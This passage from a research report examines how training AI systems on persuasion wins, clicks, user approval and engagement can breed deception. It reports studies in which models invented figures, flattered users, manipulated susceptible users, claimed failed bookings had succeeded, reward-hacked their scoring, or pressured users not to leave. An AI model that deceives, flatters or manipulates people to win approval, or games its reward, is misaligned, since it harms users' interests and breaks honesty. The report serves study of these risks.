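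| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 → 1.7% | 1.6 → 1.9% | 1.0 → 1.2% | 1.0 → 1.4% |

The share of flagged outputs rose in most cases. The exception is Llama on social media, where training raised the win rate but lowered the share of posts with unsupported figures. Qwen's share of such posts nearly tripled, but it was still lower than Llama's.

El and Zou's abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but the gain is from a copy trained only on messages and the rise is from a copy trained on thoughts as well. Deceptive marketing rose 5.7% in the messages-only copy. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama, but the harms (22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric) come from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures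 all come from one model trained in one way. El and Zou kept the same pairings in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The mismatch overstates the rise in deceptive marketing but understates the rise in election disinformation, which was 26.2% for the Llama copy that gained 4.9 points.

### How well the result holds up

Several of the rises are small enough to be noise. El and Zou ran each probe three times and averaged the results. In two of the three runs for deceptive marketing, the probe flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. The 14.0% rise comes entirely from the other run, in which the probe happened to flag fewer of the untrained model's pitches.

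El and Zou repeated everything with a second audience of simulated people, whom they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as often on average as they had with the first audience. Populist phrases rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation in sales by 18%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, three of the four trained models produced fewer unsupported figures than before training. Only the Qwen copy trained on thoughts produced more, with a rise of 77.4%, compared with 188.6% for the first audience.

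Those two percentages differ because Qwen's rate before training was 1.66% in one set of results and 2.70% in the other. Its rate after training was 4.79% with both audiences. The untrained model had learned nothing from either audience, so the difference in starting points is probably chance variation between two batches of posts. The same is true of Llama, whose untrained rate was 7.78% in one batch and 5.86% in the other. Its disinformation fell by 28.9% from the higher starting point and by 3.4% from the lower one. Qwen's increase on social media therefore looks real but smaller than reported, and Llama's improvement may be mostly chance.

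It is also unclear whether deception won over the audience. Training added unsupported figures to about 3 in every 100 of Qwen's social media posts. Even if all of those posts won their pairings, when they would otherwise have had an even chance, that would explain only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points. The rest must come from something else, such as a livelier style, so a company could in principle filter out the inventions and keep most of the gain. In sales, deception rose most for Qwen, whose win rate barely moved. This looks more like a side effect of fine-tuning than a trade of honesty for wins. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two explanations, but El and Zou do not report such a test.

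El and Zou tested one result on real people. Thirty-eight participants who had passed attention checks each read up to 25 pairs of sales pitches and chose the pitch in each pair that would make them more likely to buy. One pitch came from the untrained Llama and the other from the copy trained on messages and thoughts. Participants picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in simulation. The result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the statistical test treats all the choices as independent even though each person made many of them and many people judged the same pair. The match is still good evidence that a simulated audience can replace a real one when a model is learning to sell. But participants didn't spend any money, and El and Zou did not test the campaign statements or social media posts on people. They note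 that real users might know enough to punish made-up claims, which would weaken the incentive to make them.

Later work supports the general worry without repeating this experiment. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also reports that models can start to misbehave, without being told to, when reinforcement learning rewards them only for persuasion. It finds that safeguards can reduce the problem, which fits the idea that most of the persuasive gain does not depend on deception. *Toolflation* (2026), a study of AI agents that sell software tools, lists several related experiments in simulated markets. In one, AI merchants told to beat a rival claimed features that their products lacked, even though the researchers had also told them to be honest. In another, AI sellers shipped lower-quality products than they advertised. Telling a model to win can apparently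 be enough to produce false claims, without further training.

There are few obstacles to this kind of training. Each of El and Zou's fine-tuning runs took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company's system rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the tasks of selling products and attracting likes.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

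Meta has done something similar with a real audience. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model, AdLlama, on the clicks of Facebook users. The model was trained for a tool in Meta's advertising software that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can choose, edit or ignore.

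They started from advertisers' own past experiments. Many had run the same advertisement with several human-written texts, keeping the picture and the target audience the same, so any difference in clicks came down to the wording or to chance. This gave about 7 million pairs of texts, each text with at least 2,000 views. From these the researchers trained a reward model, which gives every text a score r such that:

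P(text 1 gets the higher click rate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%. On new pairs, the reward model predicted the winner only about 57% of the time. Clicks depend on much besides wording, but even a weak predictor can be useful when a model learns from it millions of times.

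Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make a language model write texts with high scores. They subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and another for length, because the model had tended to write too much. After a certain point, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its scoring system. The researchers dealt with it by choosing an earlier version of the model, using a separate reward model and a few human ratings.

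In early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers randomly received either AdLlama or an older model that Meta had trained to imitate good advertisements. Over ten weeks, the click rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. The 6.7% estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%. It is not comparable with El and Zou's 6.3% for sales, which counts pairings won. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which suggests that they preferred its suggestions. Because the comparison was with another AI model, it does not show whether AdLlama writes better advertisements than people do.

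Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the advertisements were true. They measured clicks, views, and how many advertisements and versions advertisers created. They discuss limitations in creativity, tone and variety, but not accuracy. Their check for reward hacking caught visibly bad text, but a fluent false claim about a product might well have passed it. AdLlama did have a safeguard that El and Zou's models lacked. An advertiser, who knows the product, had to approve each text before anyone else saw it. That protects customers from accidental inventions, but not from exaggerations that suit the advertiser.

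Newer systems optimise for outcomes closer to a sale and use live feedback. *RELATE* (2026), another system that uses reinforcement learning to generate advertising text, rewards a mixture of creative quality, variety and conversion rate (how often people go on to buy or sign up). An empty promise is less likely to win a sale than a click, but a false description can win both. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that Meta has used in three large optimisation campaigns. A language model, guided by past experiments, produces and selects candidate messages. The system then tests them on live traffic and shows the weaker ones less often as results come in.

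Meta could find out whether training on clicks makes advertisements less honest. The company has the advertiser's original for every text that AdLlama suggested, so it could count how often each model added a claim that was not in the original, and check whether those versions drew more clicks.

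## How chatbots trained on user approval come to flatter and hold on to users

Unlike AdLlama, which writes text that competes for attention on a Facebook page, a chatbot competes for attention itself, because its user can always close the app. The company that runs it can measure whether people liked an answer, how long they talked and whether they came back the next day, and use any of these measures to change the product. One likely side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

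### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers take a model trained to predict text, train it to imitate ideal answers, and then use reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each answer. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Each signal has a weight, as each reaction does in a feed's ranking formula.

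A company can find out what users like by counting the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they give answers. These ratings are free, while paid raters are expensive. But a rating only records how an answer seemed at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may approve of an encouraging answer and regret following it six months later, and the training data won't include that regret.

Usage can also affect a model without being part of the reward. In A/B tests before a launch, OpenAI gives candidate versions to a small number of users and compares ratings, preferences and usage patterns. If the company then releases the version that brings people back most often, it has selected for return visits even though it never trained the model on them. Klenk's website owner selects for sales in the same way, using software that keeps whichever page design sells most.

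Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, optimised for engagement more directly. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues at the company described a reward model trained on signals collected automatically from users' conversations. The chatbot generated several replies to each message, and the system discarded those that the reward model scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this filtering made the average conversation up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves implies that neither figure shows whether the users were better off.

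### Why susceptible users may get different answers

People differ in what they approve of, so a model trained on approval may learn to treat them differently. Suppose that a share s of users are susceptible, meaning that they reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. They approve of encouragement with probability a, other users approve of it with probability b, and everyone approves of honest advice with probability h. The average approval is then:

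honest advice for everyone: h

encouragement for everyone: s × a + (1 − s) × b

encouragement for susceptible users only: s × a + (1 − s) × h

Suppose honest advice gets an approval of h = 0.6 from all users, while encouragement gets a = 0.9 from susceptible users and b = 0.1 from the rest. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average approval is 0.6 for honest advice, 0.116 for encouraging everyone, and 0.606 for encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest honest advice. With these numbers, encouraging everyone gets more approval than honest advice only if more than 62.5% of users are susceptible. Targeted encouragement gets more approval however few susceptible users there are, provided that the chatbot can identify them from the conversation.

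The gain is tiny, so training might easily fail to find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it would. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and let it talk to simulated users, mostly played by the same kind of model. In each round they trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They built four settings in which bad behaviour could win approval:

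| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as a first cigarette | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
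| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful behaviour. The background text implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, because it could identify them from other cues.

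Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the resulting model no longer lied about bookings being successful but steered people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

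These experiments show that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and they call the risky-step setting unrealistic. They didn't train on real users' feedback, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

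A chatbot trained on users' own ratings could learn to manipulate the users who are susceptible to it. Training on paid raters' judgements mostly avoids this risk, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. It may know a lot about a user, especially if it remembers past conversations. Even if only a small share of users are susceptible, that can be a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, though attachment is not the same as susceptibility to manipulation.

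### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The company wrote that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

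OpenAI's tests before the launch had generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the test results and user feedback and launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

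*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for ChatGPT. Four employees said the flattering version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to keep conversations going.

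The version that OpenAI restored after the withdrawal was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying. In August the company released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

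OpenAI used return visits to help choose between versions of a model, but nothing in the reporting shows that it trained a model to maximise return visits. The case is also limited evidence about thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several parts of the model at once.

### Where the flattery comes from

Researchers have mostly blamed sycophancy on preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops this explanation and cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after such training.

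Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked at which stage of training sycophancy appears. They used three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have published a copy from each stage. Three tests measured whether each copy dropped correct answers under pressure, repeated the user's opinions, and took the user's side in personal dilemmas. The copies that had only learned to imitate example answers were already about as sycophantic, on average, as the finished models. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

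Sycophancy sometimes kept growing after preference training. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 80% of the time after learning from examples, 82% after preference training and 94% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than people's preferences. If they are right, a company that stopped using ratings would still have a flattering chatbot. But the ratings may have influenced the examples. OpenAI's example answers come partly from existing models, so flattery that one model learned from ratings could pass to the next through imitation. Yang and colleagues also studied models trained on fixed sets of preferences, not on live ratings from a chatbot's own users, which OpenAI added in April 2025.

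### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Flattery would matter less if people discounted it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether they do, using advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post used, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

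In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. People who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

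Participants also trusted the chatbot that endorsed their behaviour more, rated its answers 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In separate experiments, people imagined being in a conflict, read a reply and then wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who read a reply endorsing their behaviour, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system made them trust it less, but the advice swayed their judgement just as much.

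Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral answers as support. This leaves a large uncertainty, since some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers also asked participants whether they would return, but didn't observe whether they did.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default version of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with versions instructed to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter heavily. On one set of opinion questions, the default version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the heavily flattering version. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the default version ended up correct 59.6% of the time, compared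 with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the heavily flattering version.

About 400 people then either discussed policy with one of these versions or used it to improve their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Extra flattery did not raise ratings significantly above the default's. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter about as much as users like. But each group had only about 50 people per task, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

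The emails turned out about equally good whichever version people used, so the higher ratings did not reflect better results. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions about equally often with every version, though the accuracy-first one more often left them less confident. (Whether chatbots that set out to change political opinions succeed is a separate question.)

People may not notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted invasions of privacy and commercial bias, but they often missed flattery or took it for normal politeness.

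### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps can keep users more directly, by pressuring them to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often six popular apps do this. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four rounds and said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, a hook or some other pressure to stay, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, never did.

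To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. Each person then received one of six replies, chosen at random. These are the averages for three of them:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
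| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest increase as up to 14 times, but the baseline was a quarter of a message. Some of the increase also came from people having to reply to find out what the "one more thing" was. Still, a 13-word line kept people for more than a minute after they had decided to leave, and it worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

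The hook kept participants writing by making them curious, while the other tactics often did so by making them angry. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. Guilt had no measurable effect, perhaps because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm".

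Another 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The pleading reply raised the average rating from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and a reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm raised it to 74. The curiosity hook had no significant effect. A company that watched both usage and cancellations would therefore drop the pleading and keep the hook, even though participants recognised the hook as manipulative.

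The study can't show why the apps behave this way. A company might have written these replies into the chatbot's instructions, trained it on engagement as Chai did, or used a model trained on fiction with many dramatic farewells. Some of the apps also offer characters that users created. In the three sets of chat records that the researchers examined, people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations.

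### Advertising inside the chat

ChatGPT long depended on subscriptions and business customers, which gave OpenAI less reason than Facebook to want long sessions. That changed in February 2026, when OpenAI launched advertisements. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to pay for the free version. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which covered 89 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December the company's finance chief put the annual rate at $3 billion. That rate is extrapolated from a busy shopping period, so it may not last.

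In May 2025, Google began showing desktop users advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). One model reads the conversation and suggests advertisements that might fit, while a separate system writes the reply. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that advertisers compete for the space in an auction. This design does not remove the commercial incentive to keep people talking.

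A company can easily make its chatbot advertise by instructing it to recommend sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models under such instructions. It found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations by asking for a table in a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), though this helps only people who suspect they need it. The experimental conditions in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) range from a chatbot that lists sponsored products first but describes them neutrally to one that promotes them while hiding that it is doing so.

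### Whether coming back means the product is useful

People also return to things that help them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI also says, in advertising principles published in January 2026, that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The two statements are consistent, because a good assistant may finish a job in two minutes and be used again the next morning. Return visits are therefore a better sign of usefulness than long sessions.

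But they are not a reliable sign, because the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw did well on this measure. A company could learn more by randomly assigning users to versions that are equally accurate but differ in how much they flatter, and tracking those users for several months. If the less flattering version kept as many users, that would suggest they don't return for the flattery. The existing experiments come close to this test, but Naveed and Fain's instructions changed accuracy and tone together, and Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions.

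It would also help to ask people some weeks later whether the advice worked out, and compare their answers with their original ratings. If people return because a chatbot is useful, the versions that bring more people back should also get better answers to the later question. A companion app company could remove attempts to keep users talking from its replies to goodbyes and see whether people still came back the next day.

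Averages can hide manipulation that targets only a few users, as in the result with 2% of users. In the worked example above, targeting the susceptible users raised average approval by less than one percentage point, which a company could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality. Only the companies have the records needed to check whether extra use comes from many people with new tasks or from a few people in ever longer conversations. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, part of a report on AI and human autonomy, makes this point about social media, where platforms have cited inconclusive research in court while withholding the data that could settle it. CFG recommends that the rules for AI include data access for independent researchers from the start.

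## Whether AI persuades better than people in conversation

Researchers test whether AI persuades better than people by having both argue for the same positions with similar listeners. In one such test in 2026, AI models clearly beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The models seem to have an advantage mainly because they make more factual claims in a conversation, though not all of those claims are true.

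### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this version:

1. A participant rates their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100.
2. Software randomly assigns them a partner for a text conversation. The partner is either a human or an AI model arguing for the position. Participants in a control group chat with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.
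3. The two take turns to write, for a median of 14 minutes. The participant can leave after the second exchange.
4. The participant rates the position again.

The persuasive effect is then:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

The researchers also adjust for the first ratings. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, the persuaded group ends at 53, and the control group ends at 41. The effect is 12 points, not 13, because ratings rose by a point without persuasion. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

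### From parity to a clear lead

Earlier research found no advantage for AI. A 2023 meta-analysis pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven newer studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which is indistinguishable from zero.

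That average combines very different experiments. Five of its 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven come from single messages, not conversations. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the topic together explained most of the variation between results, but with only 12 estimates a good fit can easily arise by chance. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the newer experiments, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong answers in a live quiz.

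In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Advertisements are a weak baseline, though, because they cannot respond to what a person says.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose much stronger opponents. Across four studies they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models included ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Opus. The human persuaders came from four groups:

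| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers, who worked for a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

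Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second attempt. For two four-hour sessions they used a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

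After coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. (The table gives 4.6 instead of 6.0 because it uses AI's average over three studies.) The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI.

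The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers limited its replies to about the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limited AI still had more exchanges per conversation, 6.4 against the debaters' 4.7, and wrote roughly a quarter more words in total, so the debaters were at least as persuasive per word.

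Speed and length changed together, so it is unclear from this result which mattered more. To keep out AI-written messages, the software also stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared paragraphs could send far more text than these debaters did, and might narrow the gap without AI.

### Donations, and what remains months later

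People can report a new attitude on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the fourth study measured donations. Each participant got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group talked about something else.

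The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. It also compares increases over the control group, not total donations. The canvassers had to type, although they usually speak to people.

In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three studies rated their positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation study received a new £1, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. AI's small remaining effect on attitudes counts against the common suspicion that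 participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

### What makes a model persuasive

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for what makes AI persuasive. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

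Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable chatbot, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also optimised models for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener, had the chatbot write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. Chai Research used the same method to lengthen conversations. In this study, the method added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained heavily. It made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of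 GPT-4o. Anyone with a good computer can run a model of that size, so the most persuasive AI need not belong to the largest companies.

Instructions mattered too. Each model received one of eight, at random. Telling it to provide facts and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. (Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.)

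The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more fact-checkable claims. On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by 4.2. Later claims probably add less than earlier ones.

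This evidence is strong but indirect, because nobody has varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. If the number of claims is the cause, each claim might add a little to the persuasive effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves.

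### The cost in accuracy

Most of the claims in the 2025 project were true. The researchers used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 of them, and it judged 81% to be accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose:

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
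|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with newer post-training | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models choosing replies with a reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models imitating successful conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| A large Llama model told to make up information | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

The instruction to provide facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. Under it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model told to produce many facts apparently runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points. The model would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or six or seven, would be false or misleading.

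The last row of the table suggests that the false claims are a by-product. Telling the Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, and across all conditions, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. A company could therefore try to remove the falsehoods while keeping the persuasiveness, much as it could try to remove them while keeping the engagement that El and Zou's models gained from training.

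People might not notice when an AI persuader makes false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Human persuaders also made false claims. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans, while others were much less accurate.

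### Voters and telephone calls

People have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. The models moved a candidate's opponents more than they strengthened existing support, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). In a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, the effects reached double digits on a 100-point scale.

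Lin and colleagues looked for 27 persuasive strategies in the conversations. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less effective. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, but Lin and colleagues again found that inaccuracy did not make the models more persuasive. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

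Nature Asia points out that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They also had to talk to it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports far smaller effects when a chatbot made its case only if the subject came up.

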